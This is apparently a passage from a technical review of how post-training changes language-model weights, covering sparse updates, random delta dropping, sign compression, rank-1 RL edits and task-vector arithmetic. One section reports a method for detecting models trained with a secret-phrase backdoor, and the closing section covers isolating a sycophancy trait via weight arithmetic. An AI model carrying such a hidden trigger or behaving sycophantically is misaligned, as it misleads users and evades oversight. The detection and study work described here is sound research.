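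Both can be right. Adam moves nearly all weights by similar amounts at each step, so matrices with weights of similar size should have similar shares of changed weights. In the block that Zhu and colleagues examined, about 54% to 64% of the weights changed in each kind of matrix, judging by the chance levels they give for their overlaps. How far the weights end up from where they started depends on how consistently their steps point the same way, which may vary much more between matrices.

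Ghosh and colleagues used their measurements to decide where to put the adapters. GRPO with adapters throughout Nemotron-Mini-4B lowered its score on a set of programming problems from 8.8% to 6.3%. With adapters only in the first two and last two layers, the score rose to 10.1%. With a larger reward for correct code and adapters only in the value and output matrices, the score reached 11.8%. Training a small part of a network can therefore work better than training all of it, but this doesn't mean that ordinary RL confines its useful changes to the same part.

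Sparse RL updates still change some weights in almost every neuron, because the changes are spread over all layers. If RL changes 4% of the weights, a neuron with 4,096 inputs has on average about 160 changed weights in each of its rows. The "subnetwork" is therefore a set of individual connections in almost every part of the model, not a separate set of neurons.

In one sense these connections contain everything that training added. If a developer releases both models in bf16, resetting the changed weights restores the old model exactly. But this follows from how Mukherjee and colleagues define the subnetwork, and it would also be true of a dense delta. The delta passes the test of separability only if a small part of it produces the new behaviour without the rest.

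The delta could contain a compact mechanism even though the 32-bit changes are dense. Training could move every weight slightly while only a few directions in the delta affect the behaviour, and a count of changed weights would not reveal this. The count also depends on the coordinates. Zhu and colleagues' rotated layers compute the same thing as the originals, yet RL changes a different set of weights in them. Because a list of changed weights can differ completely between two models that behave identically, researchers looking for a mechanism need to find out how the changes affect the model's computations.

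## How much of the weight delta does the new behaviour need?

Removing part of a delta and running the model with the rest tests whether the behaviour depends on the removed part, which singular values and counts of changed weights can't show. Researchers developed this kind of removal mostly to save memory, since a company that serves hundreds of fine-tuned models can then store one base model and many small deltas.

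### Dropping most of the delta at random

The crudest cut came early. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced DARE (drop and rescale), which treats every entry of the delta separately:

Δ̂ᵢⱼ = 0 with probability p, and ΔWᵢⱼ/(1 − p) otherwise.

With p = 0.9, DARE keeps about one entry in ten and multiplies each one it keeps by ten. The toy delta has only four entries, so DARE would delete all four about two-thirds of the time.

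Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the delta from SFT models of the Llama 2 generation and rescaled what remained, and the models' scores hardly changed. WizardMath-70B, a model trained on mathematics, still performed well with 99% of its delta gone, though the 7B and 13B versions failed at that rate. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% made the models noticeably worse.

The reason is averaging. A delta changes output i of a matrix by the sum of ΔWᵢⱼxⱼ over all inputs j. Suppose there are 4,096 inputs and each contributes the same amount c, for a total of 4,096c. Dropping 90% of the entries and multiplying the rest by ten leaves the expected total unchanged, and the random error has a standard deviation of

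c√(4,096 × 0.9/0.1) = 192c,

which is 4.7% of the total. At a drop rate of 99% the error grows to about 16%.

If the contributions have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically only about √4,096 × c = 64c. The error is still 192c, three times the signal. The ratio is the same for the whole matrix. At a 90% drop rate, DARE adds noise with three times the norm of the delta, and at 99%, ten times. The model still works even though most of what DARE adds to the base weights is noise.

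The new behaviour can survive random dropping only if the useful part of the delta is coherent enough to stand out from the noise that dropping adds. In a square matrix 4,096 wide, with a drop rate of p = 0.9, the strongest direction of the noise has about 9% of the delta's norm, according to random-matrix theory. A direction with more than about 1% of the delta's energy (its squared norm) is stronger than that, but most of the weaker directions are lost in the noise. Wider matrices average over more inputs, which may be why larger models tolerate higher drop rates.

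The noise also has to be small compared with the base weights, or it damages everything else the model does. Altaf's random delta was no larger than the real one and still ruined Qwen3-0.6B's arithmetic, so noise three times as large would probably ruin it too.

### Where random dropping fails

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, derived a bound on the error in each output. For drop rates above one half, it holds with probability 1 − γ that

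|error| ≤ √(2p/(1 − p)) × √(n(c̄² + s²)) × √log(2/γ),

where n is the number of inputs, and c̄ and s² are the mean and variance of their contributions. The error therefore grows with the drop rate and with the size of the delta, and both cause failures in practice. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for four models trained on mathematics. The first three start from Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Full delta | 95% dropped | 99% dropped | 99% dropped, smaller rescaling factor |
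|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5% | 58.2% | 0% | 34.9% |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9% | 47.1% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Abel-7B | 58.3% | 37.3% | 0% | 20.2% |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0% | 0% | 0% | 19.2% |

The last column shows that the 1% of entries still held some of the ability. Multiplying them by 100 keeps the expected output right but also amplifies the noise. A smaller factor makes the average change in the output too small, but it also reduces the noise, and the model does better overall. For BERT, a small older model, the best factor was about 56 on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

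Models with large deltas fail when a much smaller share of the delta is dropped. For a MetaMath model whose training also included a large corpus of mathematical text, dropping a random 10% of the delta lowered GSM8K accuracy from 64.5% to 51%, and dropping 30% lowered it to zero. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama. When they measured its delta from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, the delta also included the changes from Code Llama's further pretraining on 500 billion tokens, and dropping 10% of it lowered the HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero. In such cases, keeping the largest entries works better than keeping random ones. The MetaMath model still scored 47.5% after losing the smallest half of its delta's entries.

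Yu and colleagues also tried dropping 10% of the fine-tuned weights instead of the delta. WizardMath-13B's GSM8K score fell from 64.2% to 0.4%, and they concluded that SFT unlocks abilities the model already has rather than introducing new ones. That may be right, but this experiment doesn't support it, because any small delta would tolerate dropping better than the full weights do, whatever the model had learned. Dropping 10% of a matrix and rescaling the rest adds noise with a third of the matrix's norm. If the delta is 2% of the size of the weights, dropping 90% of it and rescaling adds noise with only 6% of the weights' norm.

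### An account based on the loss

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, approach the question through the loss. If an edit changes the post-trained weights by E, the change in loss is the average of

Σᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ ∇Lᵢⱼ

along the straight path from the old weights to the edited ones, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. DARE removes some entries of the delta and enlarges others at random. With millions of entries, the products of delta and gradient cancel on average, and the loss should stay the same.

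To test this, they split the entries of Llama 3 8B Instruct's delta into two groups, multiplied one group by a factor k between 0.5 and 1.5, and adjusted the other so that the average factor stayed at 1. With random groups, accuracy on GSM8K was between 75% and 76% at every k. With the negative entries in one group and the positive entries in the other, it was between 74% and 76%. But when they grouped the entries by the sign of the product of delta and gradient, accuracy fell to almost zero at five of the six values of k, and to 27% at the sixth.

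A model can still work well despite large errors in individual weights if those errors are unrelated to the gradient. Tang and colleagues found settings in which they could reverse the sign of a random subset of entries with little harm. This is a reason not to read much into any single weight's change.

This account can't explain why DARE fails at 99%, because the expected change in loss is zero at any drop rate. The failure depends on the size of the random error, not its average. Judging by the signs alone, values of k above 1 in the last experiment should also have lowered the loss, at least at first, but they ruined the model too. Evidently, an edit that lines up with the gradient in every weight at once is too large for a straight-line approximation.

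### Keeping the signs

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept every entry but threw away almost everything about its size. They replaced each matrix's delta with

Δ̂ = α · sign(ΔW), where α is the average of |ΔWᵢⱼ|,

which needs one bit per weight and one number per matrix. They then tuned only the scales α, so that the compressed model's outputs matched those of the original on 800 short pieces of ordinary web text.

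For comparison, they also kept only the strongest singular directions of Llama 2 7B Chat's delta. In a square matrix 4,096 wide, 128 directions stored in 16-bit numbers take exactly as much memory as the signs of all the entries. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MT-Bench rates chat answers out of 10.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
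| Base model | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Signs, before tuning | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Signs, after tuning | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| 128 directions, before tuning | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| 128 directions, after tuning | 43.3 | 11.8 | 5.85 |
| 16 directions, after tuning | 42.4 | 5.1 | 4.99 |

Keeping the signs of the weight delta preserved the chat behaviour better than keeping its strongest directions. On GSM8K, the two methods scored almost the same before tuning, so much of the gap after tuning comes from how well each responds to it. With only 16 directions, the model did worse at arithmetic than the base model, which suggests that the discarded directions were correcting side effects of the strong ones.

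If a delta's entries follow a bell curve, the matrix of their signs has a cosine of about 0.80 with the delta and preserves 64% of its energy, far more than a random 10% of the entries would. This helps explain why signs work so well. The exact sizes of the entries seem to matter little. When Tang and colleagues drew them at random around the right average, the model did about as well as when every entry had the same size.

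In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025) applied the method to newer models and gave each row or each column of a matrix its own scale. They chose whichever option reproduced a layer's outputs better. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

| Model | Full delta | One scale per matrix | One scale per row or column |
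|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.3% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 70.7% | 71.1% | 71.0% |

The differences are too small to show that either kind of compression beats the full delta. The table also doesn't show how much of the delta the models needed, because Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov don't report scores for the base models, which may do just as well on such tests. In the BitDelta experiments, Llama 2 7B had a slightly higher average than its chat version on four similar benchmarks. Tests of instruction following or long reasoning would have been more informative.

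### One direction per matrix in RL

The strongest directions alone did poorly for Llama 2's chat delta, but they appear to do far better for RL. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the first piece of each matrix's delta, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. They multiplied it by

α = ‖ΔW‖/σ₁,

which gives it the norm of the whole delta, and added it to the base model. On average, the result had 99.17% of the RL model's accuracy on reasoning tests.

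This figure is a ratio of two accuracies, not a share of the improvement, so it looks more impressive than it is. In one run on Qwen3-8B-Base, the model reached 76% of its final accuracy in the first tenth of training. A run on Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, is better evidence because the model had almost no skill at the start. It won 3% of its games against a Gemini model early in training and 65% at the end. With one direction per matrix, it won 62%.

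Because of the rescaling, the experiment tests the first direction at well above its original strength. In a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, this direction held 19.3% of the delta's norm on average, or less than 4% of its energy, so matching the full norm takes a factor of about five. Cai and colleagues varied the strength and found that accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm, still more than three times the direction's original strength. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* states that the direction would be too weak to have an effect without rescaling.

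In the real RL model, the first direction can't be producing the new behaviour alone. Cai and colleagues also got considerable gains from several other strong directions when they added them one at a time. Many directions seem to push the model towards the same behaviour, and amplifying one of them can apparently substitute for the rest.

The behaviour may also be simple to trigger. When Cai and colleagues gave the base model just the first 20 tokens of the edited model's answer and let it continue, its accuracy came close to the RL model's. A change that mostly affects how an answer begins could well need little precision.

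The direction also settles early. Cai and colleagues extrapolated it linearly from checkpoints covering the first 40% of the DAPO run. The extrapolated model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.4% after the full run and 46.3% without extrapolation. For two other RL methods, the extrapolated models scored about two points below the full runs. Much of the later training therefore seems to strengthen a change that is already there.

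### Is RL really different from SFT?

Cai and colleagues report that the rank-1 result is characteristic of RL. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy relative to the fully trained model, after keeping different shares of the singular directions and rescaling.

| Training | Average norm of delta | First direction only | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher model's answers (distillation) | 21.24 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 23.3% |
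| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% | 12.3% | 46.8% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 56.4% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ranking by accuracy matches the ranking by size of the delta, from largest to smallest. The SFT delta is about a thousand times larger than the RL delta, and its first direction holds only 7.7% of the norm, so rescaling multiplies an already large change by 13. A relative accuracy of 2.5% is almost certainly below that of the base model, so the edit must have broken the model rather than just failed to pass on what SFT had taught it. A fair comparison would need SFT and RL deltas of equal size.

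The last column is also hard to reconcile with other results. Removing the weakest tenth of the directions more than halved the SFT model's accuracy, but Altaf removed the weakest 17% from the delta of Qwen3-0.6B and saw no measurable loss. This may be because Cai and colleagues' edit left the token embeddings at their base values. They found that SFT had shifted the embeddings noticeably and RL hardly at all. They also report that even the whole update did not reliably improve the SFT and distilled models.

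A theoretical argument in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting* doesn't distinguish the two methods either. It relies on the gradient for a single token being a rank-1 matrix, but this is also true in SFT, and an average of many rank-1 matrices can have any rank.

### What the rank-1 edit costs

The same paper measured what else changes when an RL model keeps only its first direction.

| Model | Instruction following (IF-Eval) | MMLU | SafetyBench |
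|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 (after RL) | 78.2 | 74.3 | 77.4 |
| The same, first direction only | 74.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO (after RL) | 53.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| The same, first direction only | 46.7 | 83.4 | 82.2 |

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* concludes that the other directions preserve abilities outside mathematics. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which seems to be the starting point for the smaller RL model, already had those abilities before RL. A simpler explanation is that amplifying the one direction harms them, because that direction also affects inputs unrelated to mathematics. Under either explanation, the edit does not cleanly pass the test of specificity. One model in the paper improved on MMLU and SafetyBench, though not on instruction following, but its training had included two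 rounds of SFT.

In another experiment, the same researchers interrupted GRPO every ten steps and replaced the accumulated delta with its first direction. The training reward was lower than in ordinary GRPO and safety scores dropped clearly, but accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower. Some of the weaker directions may therefore fit the training problems more than they improve reasoning in general.

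Even an edit of one direction per matrix changes the whole network. Qwen3-8B has 252 attention and MLP matrices, so the edit makes 252 separate rank-1 changes, each altering nearly every weight in its matrix. Cai and colleagues also tried editing only about a third of the matrices at a time, which narrows the change somewhat but still spreads it across many matrices. The smaller edit worked best with the matrices whose first direction had moved most steadily as accuracy improved, which were often MLP matrices in the middle and upper layers.

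### Shrinking the weak directions, or all of them

If the useful part of a delta lies in its strong directions, weakening the others might even improve the model. Wu and colleagues based their editing method, Timber, on this idea. It computes the effective rank of a delta, keeps that many of its strongest directions and multiplies the rest by 0.2. They reported that this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 23.7% to 28.8%.

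Altaf points out that this edit changes little. The effective rank of a delta is close to that of noise, so the cutoff for this model keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy. Altaf compared this cutoff with a lower one based on stable rank, and with a simpler edit that multiplies each matrix's whole delta by one factor, 0.75 on average. In the table, pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer to a GSM8K problem, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight answers is right.

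| Edit to the delta of Qwen3-0.6B | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber (weak directions × 0.2) | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Stable-rank cutoff (weaker directions × 0.5) | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole delta × 0.75 | 65.8% | 87.8% |

The last two edits shrink the delta to the same size, so the choice of directions brought no benefit here. On GPQA-Diamond, Timber raised accuracy by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Altaf's prompts and number of samples differed from those of Wu and colleagues, so there may still be a small real gain.

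Scaling the whole delta down isn't a general improvement either. It lowered single-answer accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 25.9% to 22.9%, though this difference too could be chance. Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct did better on most of their eight tests when the delta was weakened, but better on instruction following when it was strengthened. The best strength depends on the task, which fits poorly with the idea of a single mechanism that is either present or absent.

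Altaf also tested removing the weaker directions completely, using 300 of the problems. Deleting everything below the stable-rank cutoff, which was 59% of the delta's energy, lowered pass@1 by only 4.2 points. This suggests that a minority of the directions is enough, but the test may not be demanding. The base model already scored 59.5% on GSM8K when shown eight worked examples, so the model may need little from the delta beyond learning to answer in the right format.

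### Can the strongest directions be read as behaviours?

A direction in the weight delta is more plausibly part of a mechanism if it corresponds to something the model does. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for such directions without training data. They took the SVD of the delta of each attention-output and MLP-down matrix, the matrices that write into the residual stream, and kept the 20 strongest output directions of each. As the model processed text, they measured the cosine between each token's internal vector and each of these directions. A cosine outside the range seen in ordinary conversations suggested that the text was triggering something specific to the fine-tuning.

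Zhong and Raghunathan tested this method on models trained to behave differently whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. Across nine such setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of prompts containing the phrase and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In one model, a single direction in the fourth layer's attention output clearly separated prompts with the phrase from those without it. The method was much less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, recognising 36% to 95% of questions on that topic. Zhong and Raghunathan also describe directions in released instruct models that correspond to mathematical problem solving and the use of emoji.

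So some strong directions have a readable meaning. But a secret phrase is an unusually easy case, because training ties one distinctive input to one distinctive behaviour. The useful direction in the example was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, and a direction that responds to a behaviour does not necessarily produce it. Altaf's DPO control also suggests that the strongest directions may reflect the training text more than the lesson developers intended.

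### A small mechanism or a signal spread over many weights?

Random dropping suggests that the new behaviour is spread widely across the delta, although redundancy is often taken to mean that it sits in a small part. Deng and colleagues randomly dropped 99% of BERT's delta for judging whether film reviews are positive, and rescaled the rest by a well-chosen factor for each layer. Accuracy averaged 89.6% over four runs and varied by less than a point, compared with 90.3% for the full delta. Two random selections of 1% have almost no weights in common, so if each is enough, the signal must be spread over far more weights than any one selection contains.

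Random dropping would destroy a mechanism that depended on a dozen individual weights, but it can't rule out a new neuron, which has thousands of weights and could survive the averaging intact. BitDelta is a better test for this, because it gives every entry in a matrix's delta the same size. If 1% of the neurons in a matrix held all of the change, the average entry would be a hundredth the size of theirs, and BitDelta would shrink their changes to that average. Using a separate scale for each row or column would undo most of the shrinkage, but it changed average accuracy by less than a point. On the models and tests so far, the change therefore seems to be spread over most of each matrix, which favours diffuse reweighting.

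The RL results are more compatible with an added mechanism. A change to nearly all the weights can still be simple if it amounts to one direction in each matrix. But the experiments so far mostly show that an amplified direction is sufficient for the behaviour, not that the model needs it. The missing experiment is to remove the first direction from an RL delta and keep everything else. If accuracy stayed high, that direction would be one of many that can produce the behaviour. A collapse in accuracy would make the case for a compact mechanism much stronger.

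## Can weight deltas be added, subtracted and combined?

Instead of cutting a delta down, researchers can keep all of it and add it to a model, subtract it or combine it with other deltas. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the name "task vector" for a delta used this way. They write the edited model as

θ_new = θ + λτ

where θ is the list of all the base model's weights, τ is a task vector or a combination of several, and λ is a scaling coefficient chosen on held-out data. With a single task vector, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights away from it.

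### Subtraction, addition and analogy

To test subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They generated 1,000 texts with each version.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
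| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size subtracted | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

Subtracting the vector reduced toxicity more than training on non-toxic comments did, and it barely affected how well the model predicts ordinary text. This somewhat favours diffuse reweighting. If the toxic training had added a separate new part, there is no obvious reason why subtracting that part from a base model that never had it would reduce the model's existing toxicity. But if the new part simply pushed the output towards toxic words, subtracting it could push the output away from them.

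The addition experiments used eight image classifiers, all fine-tuned from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Models with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the separate classifiers' accuracy, and the best model with all eight added kept 91.2%. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one model trained on all eight tasks together keeps 99.4%. A single set of weights can therefore nearly match the eight classifiers, but adding task vectors produces a somewhat less accurate model.

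The results for text were weaker. Ilharco and colleagues added each of 427 downloaded task vectors to fine-tuned T5 models, and the best vector for each task raised average accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.6%.

Analogies combine the two operations. To judge whether Yelp reviews are positive without any labelled Yelp reviews, they used

τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text),

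where the "text" vectors came from training on unlabelled reviews. In the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% with the Amazon sentiment vector alone to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. In the largest model, the gain was only 0.1 points.

### Why small deltas should add up

If a delta Δ is small enough, its effect on the log-probability of an answer is approximately linear:

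log p(θ + Δ) ≈ log p(θ) + Δ · ∇log p(θ)

The gradient ∇log p(θ) is the rate at which the log-probability changes with each weight. Adding two deltas changes the log-probability by approximately Δ₁ · ∇log p(θ) + Δ₂ · ∇log p(θ), which is the sum of their separate effects. Subtracting a delta should likewise reverse its effect, and halving the delta should halve it. The deltas don't have to be separate mechanisms for this to hold, because any network whose output varies smoothly with its weights behaves this way for small enough changes.

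Ichinose, Ma and colleagues applied the formula to the chat vector, the delta from a model's whole post-training, in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026). They generated answers by repeatedly choosing the plausible token whose log-probability had risen most in post-training. By the formula, this is the token whose gradient lines up best with the chat vector. Training on these answers moved a model's weights in a direction closer to the chat vector than training on ordinary answers did. This result fits the approximation but doesn't show how accurate it is.

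Ichinose and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that the delta is small relative to the weights. But Mistral's delta of about 1% visibly changed the model's behaviour, and the approximation has to fail when the effects are large. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5, and each of two deltas alone raises its log-probability by 0.5, which brings the probability to 0.82. If the two effects added, the probability would be 1.36, which is impossible.

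### Where the linear approximation falls short

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether linearity explains task arithmetic. They made a linear approximation of CLIP around its pretrained weights, then added the same eight task vectors to the original model and the approximation, choosing the best scaling for each. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tasks.

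| CLIP image model | No edit | Eight vectors added | Eight vectors added, linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 65.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |

The linear approximation recovers between 38% and 52% of the gain, with the largest share in the largest model. It may be better for the much smaller deltas that RL produces in language models, which these experiments did not cover.

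Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose *weight disentanglement* as the property that makes task arithmetic work: each delta changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. For two tasks, the combined model f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) should then give the same output as

- f(x; θ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1,
- f(x; θ + α₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2,
- f(x; θ) for any other input.

Each delta can have an arbitrarily nonlinear effect, as long as it affects only its own task. The disentanglement error measures how far a model falls short of this. It is the share of predictions on each task that change when the other task's delta is also added, summed over the two tasks. In CLIP, the error was small near the pretrained weights and grew when the scaling coefficients exceeded 1.

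This property seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights instead, the separate models averaged 48.5%, but adding their deltas gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. The size of the deltas doesn't seem to fully explain this, although training from scratch probably moves the weights much further. Linearised versions, in which the effects of deltas add exactly at any size, also fell from 27.8% to 3.8% when their deltas were added. Even with linearity, adding deltas evidently fails if each one also disturbs the other tasks.

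When started from pretrained weights, the same linearised training improved the results of adding weight deltas by up to 5.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty to this kind of training to encourage further disentanglement.

The definition suits post-training less well than image tasks, where a photo of a car and a handwritten digit are clearly different inputs. A delta that makes a model polite or honest is supposed to affect nearly every prompt, so two such deltas can't apply to separate inputs. If they combine well, it must be because they change different aspects of the same answers.

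### A two-task example

A single neuron with two weights can show how interference arises. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and task B requires −1 for the input (0, 1). Training on each task separately gives the deltas τ_A = (1, 0) and τ_B = (0, −1). Their sum, (1, −1), solves both tasks exactly.

Now suppose task B's input is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with A's. Gradient descent moves the weights along the input, so training on B gives τ_B = (−0.6, −0.8). The sum of the two deltas is (0.4, −0.8), which outputs 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. Each output is 60% smaller than after training on that task alone, and the cosine between the deltas is −0.6. The weights (1, −2) would solve both tasks, and training on both at once would find them, so the conflict comes from adding separately trained deltas, not from the tasks being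 incompatible.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are usually close to orthogonal (their cosine is near 0), and speculated that this is why they can be added. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) says that addition relies critically on orthogonality. But Ilharco and colleagues never tested this explanation, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes.

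Orthogonal deltas can still interfere. In a version of the example with a second output neuron, both tasks use the input (1, 0). Task A should produce the output (1, 0) and task B the output (0, 1). Delta A then has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and delta B has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Their cosine is 0, yet the combined model produces (1, 1) for both tasks. Interference depends on what each delta does to the other task's inputs, which the cosine between the deltas doesn't measure.

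A low cosine is also the default in a large model, so it may mean very little. Two random vectors with 1.5 billion entries typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 in magnitude. A high cosine is informative because it is unlikely to arise by chance.

### Angles between training methods

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared deltas from different training methods. They trained LoRA adapters on the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same random seed, using a stronger model's answers to mathematics problems. The table gives each delta's cosine similarity with the delta from SFT on all the answers, right or wrong.

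| Method | How it uses the answers | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | correct answers only | 0.977 |
| RIFT | all answers, weighted by reward | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | reward minus group average | about 0.74 |
| DFT | less weight on tokens the model finds unlikely | 0.572 |
| DPO | pairs of better and worse answers | about 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | the model's own answers | 0.025 |

Leaving out the wrong answers hardly changes the direction of the delta. This suggests that the SFT-like methods mostly teach the model to write like the stronger model, whether or not its answers are right. The shared direction wasn't useful, since accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.0% to 87.6% after SFT, while DPO and online GRPO barely changed it.

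Nikolich and colleagues report that the DPO delta is at an angle of 74 to 89 degrees to the deltas from the other methods, but we can't tell from their experiment how much of that angle comes from DPO itself. They trained DPO at a tenth of the learning rate used for the other methods, and on about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 answers. A tenfold change in learning rate is enough by itself to lower the cosine between two SFT deltas to about 0.55, which is an angle of about 57 degrees.

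Changing the random seed has an even larger effect. The deltas from two SFT runs that differed only in their seed had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. LoRA starts one of its two thin matrices at random, and this largely determines which input directions the delta uses. The strongest output directions of the two deltas still agreed almost perfectly (0.99), and loss did not rise along the straight line from one to the other. Two nearly orthogonal deltas can therefore make the model behave in practically the same way.

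Nikolich and colleagues attribute online GRPO's separate direction to training on the model's own answers, which fits the near-orthogonal SFT and RL deltas that Qi and colleagues measured. That may be right, but online GRPO and its variant DAPO both train this way, and their deltas had a cosine of −0.16 with each other, so they don't share a common RL direction.

### SFT and RL deltas across tasks

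Training on different tasks may also change the weights in conflicting directions. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The SFT deltas had an average norm of 7.4 and overlapped substantially, with cosines between tasks ranging from about 0.1 to nearly 1 in absolute value, and some were negative. The RL deltas had an average norm of about 0.03 and cosines of around 0.00001.

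They then repeated the training on all the weights and added the four deltas. "Retained" is the share of the separately trained models' accuracy that the combined model kept. The last two columns give the average change from the starting model, in points.

| Model and training | Retained | Change, trained separately | Change, deltas added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, SFT | 65.4% | +5.5 | −9.2 |
| 1.5B, RL | 94.2% | +9.3 | +6.6 |
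| 7B, SFT | 66.6% | +3.8 | −16.4 |
| 7B, RL | 95.1% | +6.5 | +3.3 |

RL deltas combine much better than SFT deltas, although the combined RL models kept only 71% and 51% of the improvement over the starting models.

Averaging the SFT deltas instead of adding them also left both models far below their starting points. An average can't be larger than the largest delta in it, so size alone doesn't explain the failure, and the SFT deltas do conflict with each other.

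Averaging the four RL deltas reduces each one to a quarter of its strength. If their effects were linear and limited to their own tasks, the average gain in the 1.5B model should have fallen to about 2.3 points, but it was 6.1. Either an RL delta still produces most of its gain at quarter strength, or the deltas improve performance on each other's tasks. RL on mathematics alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, which supports the second explanation. Nearly orthogonal deltas can therefore still change the model's answers to the same inputs.

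Leaving one RL delta out of the sum tests whether its effect is specific to its own task. Doing so lowered accuracy on that task by 7.1 points on average and raised accuracy on the other tasks by 0.6 points. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add and remove skills one at a time. However, the deltas came from four separate training runs, so the result doesn't show whether the changes from a single run can be separated.

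Zhu, Jin and colleagues attribute the low overlap largely to GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward. They prove that the inner product of two tasks' gradients is at most M₁M₂ for SFT and V₁V₂ for RL, where M is the typical size of a gradient and V is how much the gradients vary between different answers to the same problem. In their measurements, V is much smaller than M. But short gradients also have a small inner product, so the bound doesn't show that the gradients are orthogonal.

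The comparison has other weaknesses. SFT used about three times RL's learning rate and mostly different data. Its training answers came from other models, and their shared style could explain much of the overlap. The most useful control would be two RL runs on the same task with different seeds. If those deltas were also orthogonal, the low cosines between tasks would not be evidence that RL keeps tasks separate.

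### Adding and subtracting character traits

A task vector for a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also contains everything else the model learned from the training text, such as the length and format of the answers. Altaf's DPO experiment suggests that these other changes can make up most of the delta. To isolate the trait, Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune a second model to show the opposite trait and subtract its delta from the first. If the deltas are c + t and c − t, where t is the trait and c is what the two runs share, the difference is 2t.

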